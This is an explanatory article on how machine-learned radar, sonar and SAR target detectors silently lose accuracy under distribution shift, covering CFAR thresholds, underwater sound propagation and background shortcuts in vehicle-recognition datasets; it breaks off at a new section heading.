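# Silent degradation of machine-learned detectors in radar, sonar and other sensing

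## What does it mean for a learned detector to degrade silently?

A learned detector is a program that reports targets, such as ships, vehicles or aircraft, in data from a radar, sonar or other sensor, using a rule it learned from examples rather than a formula written by an engineer. Each example pairs a piece of sensor data with a label that gives the true answer ("target present", "no target" or the type of target). The program works well as long as the data it receives in use resemble the examples. When the season, the sea, the sensor or the targets change, it can begin to miss targets or report ones that are not there. The detector degrades silently when it loses accuracy without producing an error message, a warning or a visible change in its output.

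A learned detector degrades when the numbers it holds in memory no longer match the outside world. The word "degradation" can mislead, because nothing in the program wears out. A detector that worked in June can perform worse in December with exactly the same numbers in memory.

Older detectors have a version of the same problem. Engineers designed them around a statistical model of clutter, the unwanted returns from ground, sea or rain. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that the performance of these detectors depends on how well the model matches the actual clutter. Learned detectors have done better in complicated scenes, but they rely on the assumption that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. This assumption is harder to inspect than a formula.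 Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a program which learns from examples has no written specification, so the limits within which it works are hard to determine.

### From echo to report

In the marine radar that Zang and colleagues studied, one observation begins as a burst of pulses. The radar transmits them, records the echoes and sorts the echoes by delay, which amounts to sorting them by distance. Each slice of distance is a range cell. For one cell the radar ends up with a list of 64 complex numbers, one per pulse, each holding the strength and phase of the echo. Call the list x. If the cell is empty, x consists of clutter and receiver noise:

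x = c + n

If there is a ship in the cell, the ship's echo s lies on top:

x = s + c + n

The detector receives only the sum. A neural network uses it to compute one score for "clutter" and one for each type of target. The scores are never negative and always add up to one. In this design, the detector reports whichever class has the highest score.

Other designs report a target only when its score exceeds a threshold. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models*, ran their detector on samples known to hold only clutter and set the threshold so that a fraction of 0.002 of them scored at or above it. With 10,000 clutter samples, that would be the 20th highest score. At that threshold, their best detector found 72% of the target samples on average across nine recordings that a radar on the east coast of Canada made in November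 1993. They took the threshold from clutter in the same test data on which they measured detection, which guaranteed the false-alarm rate they wanted on that data, but the same threshold could give a different rate on another sea.

Two probabilities describe how well such a detector performs. The detection probability is the share of real targets that it reports; the rest are misses. The false-alarm probability is the share of target-free observations that it reports as targets. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Detection Theory*, a lesson for engineering students, explains that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also causes more misses. Only a stronger signal relative to the background improves both probabilities at once. For a steady target, a detection probability of 0.9 with one false alarm in a million requires a signal about 13 decibels above the noise, or roughly 20 times its power.

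Nearly everything in a learned detector is fixed before it is used. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its scores agree as well as possible with the labels of the training examples. The developers then use a second set of labelled data, the validation data, to choose the remaining settings. After that, the parameters, the list of target types and usually the threshold stay the same. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* states that choosing a threshold in advance assumes the validation data are, and remain, representative of new patients.

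The labels are imperfect. People cannot read a radar echo the way they read a photograph, so labelling takes experts and signal processing, and under strong clutter even experts label inconsistently. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of small vessels that labellers mistake for buoys. A detector can therefore go into service with errors already in it, and these should not count as degradation.

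### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), between an old source of data and a new one. Distribution shift is another name for it. The joint distribution splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how often each true answer occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Distribution shifts are usually classified by which of these factors has changed. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, also uses this classification.

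Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector that was trained mostly on clear daytime images and then has to work in heavy fog. The fog doesn't change what counts as a vehicle, but the detector saw few images like these in training. A new season or a rougher sea has a similar effect on radar. Passive sonar, which listens for ships without sending out a pulse, is also affected. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) describes how wind and waves mask the tones of a ship's machinery, and how the same ship sounds different at different ranges.

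Under label shift, the frequency of targets, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose that half the training images held a target, but only one in a thousand does in use. If a score of 0.9 was accurate in training, an image with that score is nine times as likely to arise when a target is present as when the scene is empty. Combining this ratio with the new odds of 1 to 999 by Bayes' theorem gives a 0.9% probability of a target, but the detector still reports 90%. At a fixed threshold, its detection and false-alarm probabilities are unchanged because they depend only on P(x | y), yet a far smaller share of its alerts are real. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the scores with the same theorem.

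In concept drift, the relation between the data and the truth, P(y | x), changes while the distribution of the data, P(x), stays the same. DataEval's example is a new variant of a vehicle that resembles an existing class but belongs in a different one. A missile carrier, for instance, could have a radar image that matches a lorry the detector learned to ignore. If such carriers replace lorries on the road, the incoming images look the same as before but the correct label for some of them has changed, so inspecting the images alone cannot reveal the drift.

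Real changes usually mix these kinds. A rougher sea changes the inputs, but Zang and colleagues, in their study of changing sea clutter, warn that a new clutter environment can also alter the relation between an echo and its source. An echo that almost certainly came from a buoy in calm water may come from a breaking wave in a high sea. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish changed inputs from a changed frequency of targets. If a coastal radar starts to receive more strong echoes, there may be more ships or more waves that look like ships, and without labels both explanations can fit the data equally well.

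Some shifts are harmful, meaning that they lower a model's performance, and others are not. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) builds on this distinction. Conversely, Ferreira and colleagues note that a detector can be wrong on data that look entirely like its training data.

### Changes in the sensor itself

A detector's input data can change even when the scene stays the same. Sensors age, and hardware defects add noise or displace pixels. An operator will not find the cause of such a change by examining the scene.

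A software update can do the same overnight. Sentinel-2 is a pair of European satellites that photograph the Earth's surface, and over dark surfaces their measurements sometimes come out slightly negative. The processing software used to clip those values, which lost information. From 25 January 2022, a new version kept them by adding an offset, so the recorded values changed even where the land and sea had not. The European Space Agency explained the change to users in a forum notice, *Introduction of additional Radiometric Offset in PB04.00 products*. According to Planetary Computer, an online archive that hosts the images, a model trained on data from the old version gives incorrect results on data from the new one unless the user adjusts the data first.

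Medical ultrasound is vulnerable in the same way. *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis across several clinics, found that some models still performed acceptably after a software update, while others generalised poorly. Users of the satellite data could at least read the announcement and undo the offset, but there is no such announcement when a receiver slowly loses sensitivity.

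### Why a missed target leaves no record

People notice a false alarm when they check the alert, by sending a boat or pointing a camera, and find nothing. After enough of these, they complain. A miss looks the same to the operator as an empty sea. *Introduction to Radar Systems* (ODonnell, 2002), a lecture at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a radar chain in which detection comes before tracking and the operator's display, so an echo that stays below the threshold reaches neither. It can be counted later as a miss only if someone kept the raw data and learned from another source that a target was there.

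The program raises no alarm either. Its scores add up to one for every input, including inputs unlike anything in training, so it always gives a valid answer and has no fault to log. A wrong answer can also have a high score. Even a monitor that watches the detector's reports can be left with nothing to check. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), which covers detectors for camera images, notes that detections may disappear under strong degradation.

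A detector can start missing many more targets with little change in the number of alerts operators see. Suppose a system processes 1,000,000 observations a day, 10 of which contain a target, with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. If its detection probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected number of alerts falls only from about 109 to 105 a day.

| Per day | Detection probability 0.9 | Detection probability 0.5 |
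|---|---|---|
| Targets reported | 9 | 5 |
| Targets missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 100 |
| Total alerts | about 109 | about 105 |
| Share of all observations judged correctly | 99.990% | 99.990% |

The system now misses five times as many targets, but the daily count of alerts has only fallen from about 109 to about 105. Chance moves that count by about 10 from day to day (the square root of the 100 or so false alarms, if they occur independently). The drop begins to stand out only after about 25 days, when the shortfall reaches 100 alerts and the chance variation in the total is about 50. By then the system has missed 100 targets that it would previously have caught. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because nearly all observations are empty.

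Even that drop in total alerts assumes that the false-alarm probability stays constant. If it rises from 1.00 to 1.04 in 10,000, four extra false alerts a day replace the four lost ones and the total doesn't change. A harsher background can easily raise the probability further, in which case the total increases while the detector gets worse.

A crew that investigates every alert is better off, because it would see its confirmed finds drop from nine a day to five and would probably notice within a week. But a healthy detector would also produce five finds a day if only five or six targets passed. Without separate knowledge of how many targets passed, the crew cannot tell whether the detector is failing or there are fewer targets to find.

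### What makes a detection system high-stakes

The calculation gave such a bad result because targets were rare. If a factory camera inspects a thousand parts a day, two hundred of them faulty, a fall in its detection probability from 0.9 to 0.5 would show up by the next morning as 80 missing alerts. Rare targets are one feature that makes a detection system high-stakes in the sense meant here. Another is that a miss, which may lead to a collision, an attack without warning or an untreated tumour, does far more harm than one unnecessary check. An experimental targeting program that the US Air Force tested and the Tesla driver-assistance software that US regulators have investigated are both systems of this kind.

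Whether a detector's degradation goes unnoticed also depends on when, if ever, the correct answers become known. In breast cancer screening, they become known late. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of a Google system in the British health service, compared the system's readings of 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, long enough for many cancers missed at screening to be discovered. The researchers then ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and found a distribution shift and that the threshold needed resetting.

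Radar operators often have no such follow-up. The targets they most want to find are non-cooperative, so nobody knows beforehand when they will appear or what course they will take. Zang and colleagues write that labeling these echoes afterwards requires manual checking, corroboration from other sources or later analysis, all of which are slow and expensive. If a boat crossed at night and no other sensor detected it, no other source can corroborate its echo.

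## How does a changed environment produce missed targets and false alarms?

Engineers can calculate what a harsher background does to a classical radar detector, because they chose the noise model on which it rests. The detector measures the power in each range cell and reports a target when that power exceeds a threshold T. In an empty cell the power varies at random, and in the standard model it follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones quickly become rare. If its mean is s (a noise level here, not the ship's echo of the earlier formula), the false-alarm probability is

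P_fa = exp(−T/s)

A threshold of 13.8 times the mean gives one false alarm per million empty cells. If interference doubles the mean, s, while the threshold, T, stays fixed, T/s falls from 13.8 to 6.9 and the false-alarm probability rises to one in a thousand. On a radar that tests a million cells in each sweep, operators will notice false alarms increasing from one per sweep to a thousand.

### A threshold that follows the background

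Radar engineers deal with this by letting the threshold move with the noise. A detector has a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) if its false-alarm probability stays fixed when the background level changes. The most common version, cell-averaging CFAR, goes through the cells one at a time:

1. It takes the power in the cell under test.
2. It skips the cells right beside it, called guard cells, because a large target can spill into them.
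3. It averages the power in the next M cells on both sides, which gives an estimate of s.
4. It multiplies this average by a factor a and reports a target if the cell under test exceeds the result.

If the noise doubles everywhere, the cell and the average double together, so the chance of a false alarm stays the same. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the factor:

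a = M (P_fa^(−1/M) − 1)

The CFAR detector in *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) averages 20 cells and is set for one false alarm in a thousand, for which the formula gives a factor of 8.3. If the noise were known exactly, 6.9 would be enough. The factor has to be higher because an estimate from so few cells is imprecise. *StreamAZ* (2026), which looks for ships in synthetic aperture radar images, averages more than 5,000 pixels around each one, so it needs almost no such increase.

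The property can hold over a wide range of clutter strengths. *Joint ML-Bayesian Approach to Adaptive Radar Detection* (2025) simulated a more elaborate classical detector, with its threshold set for a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 when the clutter was 30 dB (a thousand times) stronger than the receiver noise. The detector kept that probability up to 110 dB, a further hundred-million-fold increase in clutter.

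Constant false alarms do not mean constant detection, though. Take a target whose echo fluctuates from one look to the next, also with an exponential distribution. If S is the signal-to-noise ratio, as a ratio of powers, the total power in the target's cell has mean s(1 + S). Putting this mean into the first formula gives the detection probability:

P_d = exp(−T / (s(1 + S))) = P_fa^(1/(1 + S))

At a false-alarm probability of one in a million and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB (S = 100), the detector finds 87% of such targets. If the noise rises by 6 dB, to about four times its power, S falls to 14 dB, or about 25. CFAR raises the threshold by the same factor, and the detection probability drops to 59%.

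| | Original noise | Noise up 6 dB, threshold fixed | Noise up 6 dB, CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per million empty cells | 1 | about 30,000 | 1 |
| Detection probability | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

A radar with a fixed threshold still reports the targets, but among so many false alarms that the failure is obvious. If the radar uses a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector instead, the share of missed targets triples while the display looks the same as before, so an operator watching it would not notice the failure.

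A classical system can calculate how much its detection has worsened without labels, because it already estimates the noise level. The average from step 3 shows that the noise has risen fourfold, and the formula converts this into a detection probability of 0.59. The system could also express the loss as distance. Echo power falls with the fourth power of range, so with four times the receiver noise, the radar detects the same target with probability 0.87 only out to 71% of the old range.

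### Where classical CFAR fails

These calculations assume that the neighbouring cells have the same noise level as the cell under test and that the noise power follows an exponential distribution. Real surroundings often violate both assumptions.

A rain shower might return ten times as much power as the clear air beside it. For a cell just inside the rain, half of the averaged cells lie outside, so the average is 5.5 times the clear-air level instead of 10. The threshold is then too low, and the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to about 500 in a million. For a cell just outside the rain, the same average is 5.5 times what it should be, so the threshold is too high. A target there with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB has a detection probability of 0.47 instead of 0.87. A coastline has the same effect, as does a second ship among the averaged cells.

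Sea clutter violates the other assumption. Waves now and then produce spikes far stronger than an exponential distribution allows, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, model such clutter as noise whose mean power τ is itself random. In their simulations τ follows an exponential distribution too. If the neighbouring cells reveal only the overall average, which we can set to 1, the false-alarm probability at the old threshold becomes

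P_fa = ∫ exp(−13.8/τ) exp(−τ) dτ ≈ 0.002

That is about two thousand times the intended rate, at the same average power. Restoring the rate to one in a million requires a threshold 4.3 times as high, which reduces the detection probability of the 20 dB target to about 0.55. A more robust estimate of the background, which gives very strong returns less weight, restores control of the false alarm rate in pure clutter of this kind. But according to Rouzoumka and colleagues, that control can be lost again when receiver noise is added to the clutter.

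So classical CFAR is no gold standard at sea, and this is one reason why engineers turned to learned detectors in the first place.

### Why a learned detector usually lacks the property

Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *CFARnet*, call a detector CFAR if, at any given threshold, its false-alarm probability is the same in every target-free condition. Equivalently, the scores of target-free observations have the same distribution in quiet and in loud noise.

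The simplest example is a constant signal in N noisy measurements. The classical detector adds up the measurements, squares the sum and divides it by the sum of the squared measurements. When the noise gets louder, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. Without the division, the detector would separate targets from noise just as well at any single noise level, but its scores would grow with the noise, so a threshold set at one noise level would be wrong at another.

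A network could learn to divide by the noise level, but ordinary training doesn't reward this. It reduces the average error over all examples, quiet and loud together, and a network can have a low average error while producing many more false alarms at one noise level than at another. Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022), in *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate*, simulated a wide range of detection problems and found that learned detectors usually performed about as well as the classical ones, but in most of the experiments the learned detectors' false-alarm rates differed significantly between conditions.

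More training data would not fix this. *CFARnet* proves that even the detector with the lowest possible average error generally lacks the property. With many measurements and a weak signal, that detector's score approaches the classical score plus a term that depends on the noise. In the simple example, this term is the logarithm of the noise power, apart from a constant. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms would then give about 2.2% when the noise amplitude doubles. The detector makes fewer errors on average by being stricter in quiet data, where a real target usually stands far above the noise and a modest excess is probably chance. In loud data, the same relative excess is more likely to be a target.

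That calculation applies to an ideal detector with a correct model of the noise. A real network's scores can drift unpredictably up or down when the data fall outside its training range. Upward drift causes more false alarms, and downward drift causes missed targets. The network may still discriminate well despite the drift. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which checks ships' radio transmitters for impostors, a threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 20.9% at least ten days later, although the ranking of the scores was intact.

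A learned detector also has no equivalent of the formula for detection probability. That formula needs only the false-alarm probability and S, because it assumes a model of how the power of noise and of target cells is distributed. A network's score comes with no such model, and may depend partly on the background instead of the target. Engineers could still measure the noise separately and see that it had risen by 6 dB, but to find out how this affected detection they would have to test the network on labelled data from the louder conditions.

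### Training the property in

CFARnet, the method after which Diskin and colleagues named their paper, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. The developers simulate many noise conditions and generate a batch of target-free observations for each. The network scores them all. A statistical distance then compares the scores from each pair of conditions, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training minimises

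classification error + λ × (sum of the distances)

where a larger λ puts more weight on constant false alarms and less on accuracy.

In simulated noise with heavy tails, CFARnet came close to the exact classical detector in accuracy and false-alarm control. It processed 10,000 observations in 0.8 milliseconds, while the classical detector took 25. In two harder problems with correlated noise, it was slightly less accurate than the same network without the penalty when compared under a single noise condition. But it usually did best when the false-alarm probability had to stay below 1% in all conditions at once, which is closer to what a radar needs at sea.

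Diskin and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires simulated data with full control over the noise, and that very low false-alarm rates remain difficult because they require large batches. The second limit is serious for surveillance, because comparing how often two noise conditions produce a one-in-a-million score would require millions of empty observations from each. The penalty covers only the conditions that the developers thought to simulate.

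Other designs keep the CFAR procedure and use a network for a smaller part of the work. Chen, Sato and Peng (2026), in *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection*, use a network only to combine the neighbouring cells into an estimate of the background. The detector then measures how far the cell under test is from that estimate. They trained six versions on simulated clutter and tested them on real sea clutter. Three outperformed the conventional calculation, two matched it and one was slightly worse. *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) instead uses a network to sharpen the radar data before a CFAR detector processes them. A CFAR term in the network's training is meant to make the detector behave as it would on genuinely sharper data.

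The partly learned detector in *A Novel Radar Constant False Alarm Rate Detection Algorithm* (2025) keeps the noise in its output Gaussian so that the threshold can be calculated with a formula. But training makes its estimate of the noise strength inaccurate, and even small errors in that estimate can change the false alarm rate considerably. *Parameter Convergence Radar Detector Based on VAMP Deep Unfolding* (2025) reports that one threshold rule failed to control the false alarm rate when the noise value it was given was 1.2 times the true one, and proposes a rule that doesn't need this value. In the simple exponential model, a true noise power 20% above the estimate raises the false alarm rate from one in a million to one in 100,000.

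The easiest approach is to set the threshold from the network's scores on target-free data, as Hu and colleagues did. Bai, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter*, did this for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the rate stayed close to 1% on a second recording. But judging by the file names, the second recording started 22 seconds after the first, in the same sea, so the result doesn't show whether the threshold would work in different weather. Bai and colleagues leave other sea states to future work.

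Rouzoumka and colleagues set their threshold in a similar way, but also tried normalising each observation with the statistics of neighbouring ranges, much as CFAR does. On sea clutter from the South African coast, their network needed noticeably stronger targets than the classical detectors before normalisation and improved markedly after it. Combining the network with a classical detector then gave 80% detection with signals about 1 to 2 dB weaker than the classical detector needed alone.

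If one of these methods succeeds completely, the network's false-alarm rate stays constant in any noise. In four times the noise it still misses more targets, as classical CFAR does. Operators lose the flood of false alarms that might have warned them, and they still have no formula to predict how many targets the network will miss. A constant false-alarm rate is useful, but it makes a separate check on detection more important.

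### When the path of the sound changes

Under water, the environment can distort the target's own signal before it reaches the receiver. The speed of sound depends on temperature, salinity and pressure, and so changes with depth. These differences in speed bend the sound, and the surface and the seabed reflect it. A hydrophone (an underwater microphone) therefore picks up several copies of a call u(t), each with its own strength A and delay τ:

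y(t) = A₁u(t − τ₁) + A₂u(t − τ₂) + …

Two copies of a sound cancel when they arrive out of step. *On Marine Mammal Acoustic Detection Performance Bounds* (Xian, Nolte and colleagues, 2015) simulated a right whale calling 15 metres below the surface in 73 metres of water at the Hudson Canyon, off the east coast of the United States. The receiver was one kilometre away at a depth of 35 metres. If the sound travels in straight lines, the copy that bounces off the seabed travels 4.4 metres further than the direct one and arrives about 3 milliseconds later. Ignoring any phase change at the seabed, the two cancel most strongly near 169 Hz. If the water were three metres deeper, they would cancel most strongly near 149 Hz.

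The seabed also matters because it determines how much sound comes back and with what phase. Xian and colleagues allow its sound speed to range from 1,500 to 1,600 metres per second. By the law of refraction, the steepest angle at which the seabed reflects all the sound then varies from about 8 to 22 degrees. A higher sound speed in the seabed therefore preserves sound on steeper paths, so more copies reach the receiver.

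The model sets the speed of sound in the water at 1,522 metres per second near the surface and 1,484 at a depth of 50 metres, with an uncertainty of only 2 metres per second. Two sound-speed profiles within that margin gave visibly different waveforms for the same call. A network trained on recordings from one season may therefore have learned a pattern of strong and missing frequencies specific to the water conditions of that season. In other conditions, a whale or ship can make exactly the same sound, but the sound that reaches the receiver may no longer fit that pattern.

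Xian and colleagues compared how well detectors perform when given different amounts of information about the water. In the known ocean, the detector has the true sound-speed profile. In the uncertain ocean, it has 50 possible profiles and averages the evidence over all of them. In the mean ocean, it has only the average profile, which doesn't match the true one. The team tested one detector that uses the sound's phase, the exact timing of its waves, and two that use only the spectrogram, a picture of energy by time and frequency.

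The phase detector reached the theoretical optimum with the true profile. It stayed close to the optimum with the list of 50, because most pairs of possible received signals had a correlation above 0.5, but it performed worse with only the average profile. The spectrogram detectors' performance varied less from one ocean to the next. The simpler of the two hardly varied at all, but it had performed poorly from the start, especially on weak calls. Fine detail improves detection when it is correct, but it also makes the detector more sensitive to changes in the water.

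A perfectly matched detector might find a call with probability 0.95 at a false-alarm probability of 0.01. If the correlation between the expected and received signals is only 0.5, the useful part of the detector's output halves and the detection probability falls to about 0.37. The false-alarm probability stays at 0.01 because an observation without a call contains only noise, which hasn't changed. The background level is also unchanged, so even a classical detector has no equivalent of the rising noise estimate that revealed the loss in the radar example.

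These detectors were classical and the whale was simulated, so the comparison can only suggest how a network would behave. Training on recordings from many seasons and sites resembles designing for the uncertain ocean, where the detector lost little performance. Training in one place is riskier than designing for the mean ocean, because one place may not be average. A sonar crew can also lower a probe, measure the sound-speed profile and recalculate the expected signal for a classical detector, but a network trained only on sound has no input for that measurement.

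## How much accuracy do learned radar and sonar systems lose in new conditions?

No formula predicts how much accuracy a learned system will lose when conditions change, so researchers have to measure the loss. They train a network on labelled data from one set of conditions, test it on labelled data from both those conditions and new ones, and compare the scores. The reported losses range from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. They vary partly because of how different the new conditions were, but a good deal of the variation comes from how easy the test in the old conditions was.

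Most of the experiments below test classification rather than detection. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two stages of one job. Detection finds the places in a large image that may hold a target, and classification then assigns a type to each. In a classification experiment, a network receives a small image or a few seconds of sound and picks a type from a fixed list. Accuracy is the share of correct picks, so a network that guesses at random among ten types scores 10%. A fall in accuracy means that the network mislabels more vehicles or ships. A mislabeled target counts as missed only if the wrong label is a type that operators ignore.

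### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground by combining the echoes that an aircraft or satellite receives along its path. MSTAR, a public collection of SAR images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the standard test of vehicle recognition in such images for more than 25 years. Networks train on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks identify about 99% of the test images correctly.

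Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much of that score depends on the vehicle. The work is a single-author preprint with public code. Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, an image network that had first learned from photographs, and trained it separately on several versions of the same images, each 128 pixels square:

- the whole image
- the background only, with a square over the vehicle set to zero
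- the target only, with everything outside the square set to zero

Within each version, the square was the same size in every image, so it gave no information about the vehicle's size. Shaya masked the training and test images in the same way, trained each network three times with different random seeds, and averaged the results.

The network scored 99.1% on the whole image and 98.5% on the target alone. It still scored 73.3% when a blank square of 96 by 96 pixels left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A smaller blank square gave nearly the same result, so the useful information in the background was not confined to the ground right beside the vehicle.

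A classifier can identify a vehicle type from the surrounding grass if each type stood on its own patch. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that all the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but that the height, density and moisture of the plants affect how they scatter radar waves. The collection details that might show whether each type had its own patch are not public.

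As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR because the training and test images shared the same clutter, and they warned against extrapolating those scores to real conditions. Later, Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the images they gave to a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the target instead lowered accuracy only slightly more, to 27%.

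Li and colleagues measured how much the networks depended on clutter. They divided each image into target, clutter and shadow (the dark area behind the vehicle that the radar beam cannot reach). Starting from an image of pure noise, they restored one region at a time and recorded how much the network's score for the correct type rose at each step. The rise depends on the order, so they averaged it over all six possible orders to get each region's Shapley value. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total rise. The network with the best test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter, which contributed 50%, compared with 27% for the target.

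### How a shortcut turns into an error

In shortcut learning, a network learns a cue that separates the types in the training data but has no lasting connection to them. Training reinforces any cue that reduces errors, and the algorithm has no information about which pixels are relevant.

A shortcut can do more harm than a cue that merely stops working, because it can favour the wrong answer in a new scene. Suppose a network has to choose between two types of vehicle, and the vehicle's own echoes favour the right one by 4 to 1. In the training scenes, the ground also favours the right type, by 9 to 1. If the network treats these as independent evidence, the combined odds are 36 to 1. In a new scene, the ground may resemble the patch where the other type stood during training, and so favour the wrong type by 9 to 1. The combined odds for the right type are then 4 to 9, and the network reports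 the wrong type with 69% confidence, although the echoes alone would have given the right answer.

Shaya found the same shortcut in ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, which its developers contrast with MSTAR's single grass field. When training and test images came from the same scenes, the network scored 90.8% with the whole image and 63.3% with the vehicle removed, while guessing would give 2.5%. A network that received only the position of the blank square covering the vehicle scored 5.2%, so the masking itself revealed little.

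The official scene-change test uses two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training, and a factory, an urban area and woodland for testing. In that test, Shaya's square was 80 pixels wide.

| What the network received | Accuracy on training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the blank square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

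The network misidentified more than three quarters of the vehicles in the new scenes. Hiding the background raised its accuracy by 8 points, and the gain appeared in all three scenes, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

However, those 8 points are a small part of the 74 that the network lost. One reason may be that the "target only" images still contain a lot of ground. A typical vehicle's bounding box measures 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the visible square lies outside it. Another may be that the training set was narrow. The bare-soil images cover only 11 of the 40 types, so the network was trained on the other 29 only on sandstone. A system trained in many scenes might lose much less.

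The 96.8% is probably too high as a baseline. It was measured on a tenth of the training images, which Shaya set aside and also used to decide which stage of training to keep. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so if that tenth was a random sample, many of its images closely matched ones in the training data. The low figure has better support, because the dataset developers' own networks scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the same scene change, using ordinary images that record only the strength of the echo.

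### Does a radar foundation model help?

ConvNeXt had been trained on photographs, so a network trained on more radar images might have done better. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, a foundation model for SAR. A foundation model is a large network, trained on a broad collection of data and usually without labels, that others then adapt to a particular task. The developers of SARATR-X hid parts of about 180,000 radar images and trained the network to fill them in.

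SARATR-X relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt, though the two were nearly equal on whole images. On the new scenes it scored 16.8%, and again it did better with the background hidden, at 26.1%. Both networks did poorly on the new scenes, but Shaya doesn't conclude that SARATR-X handles a scene change worse than ConvNeXt, because the dataset's developers used other training settings and found SARATR-X ahead, at 19.5% against 16.5%.

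Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that training a network to fill in hidden parts of radar images teaches it to model terrain texture. This is plausible because ground takes up most of such an image. More data from the same kind of sensor does not remove a shortcut if the same cue still helps the network do the training task on that data.

### Viewing angle and gaps in the library

The radar's viewing angle can change even when the ground doesn't. In a separate experiment on ATRNet-STAR, Shaya trained networks at some viewing angles and tested them at others, using 230 training images per type regardless of the number of angles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. At angles not used in training, accuracy depended mainly on the gap to the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% for a gap of 15 degrees, 39% for 30 degrees and 26% for 45 degrees.

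Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. More data at every angle might have changed this, but Shaya did not test it.

The geometry of SAR explains why angle matters so much. A vehicle casts a radar shadow whose length is its height divided by the tangent of the viewing angle. Its roof is also closer to the radar than the ground below it, so the image shows the roof shifted towards the radar, by the height multiplied by the same tangent. Engineers call this shift layover. For a vehicle 2 metres high:

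| Angle below the horizontal | Shadow length | Shift of the roof |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71% at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 42% at 60 degrees. If geometry explains the difference, the more likely cause is layover, which changes fastest at steep angles. Shaya proposes that both layover and shadow change fastest at steep angles, but shadow changes fastest at shallow angles.

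Operators usually have a reference library that covers most vehicles at most angles. Shaya imitated this by training on images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types at two angles and the other 10 at only the first, then testing all 40 at the second. The 10 types changed between runs so that each type was tested without training images at the second angle.

| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Missing types, when the 30 others have them | The 30 library types | Missing vehicles reported as a library type |
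|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At the two larger gaps, adding second-angle images of some vehicles made the vehicles without them much harder to recognise. This looks like another shortcut. Every training image from the second angle shows one of the 30 library types, so the look of that angle becomes evidence for those types. An operator who checked the system only on vehicles in the library would see 69% to 86% accuracy and have little reason to suspect a problem with the rest.

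Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the results don't show how high the network's confidence scores were, only which type it picked. The system always knows the angle from which it took an image, so it could send the image to an analyst when the library has nothing from a similar angle.

### From simulated to measured radar images

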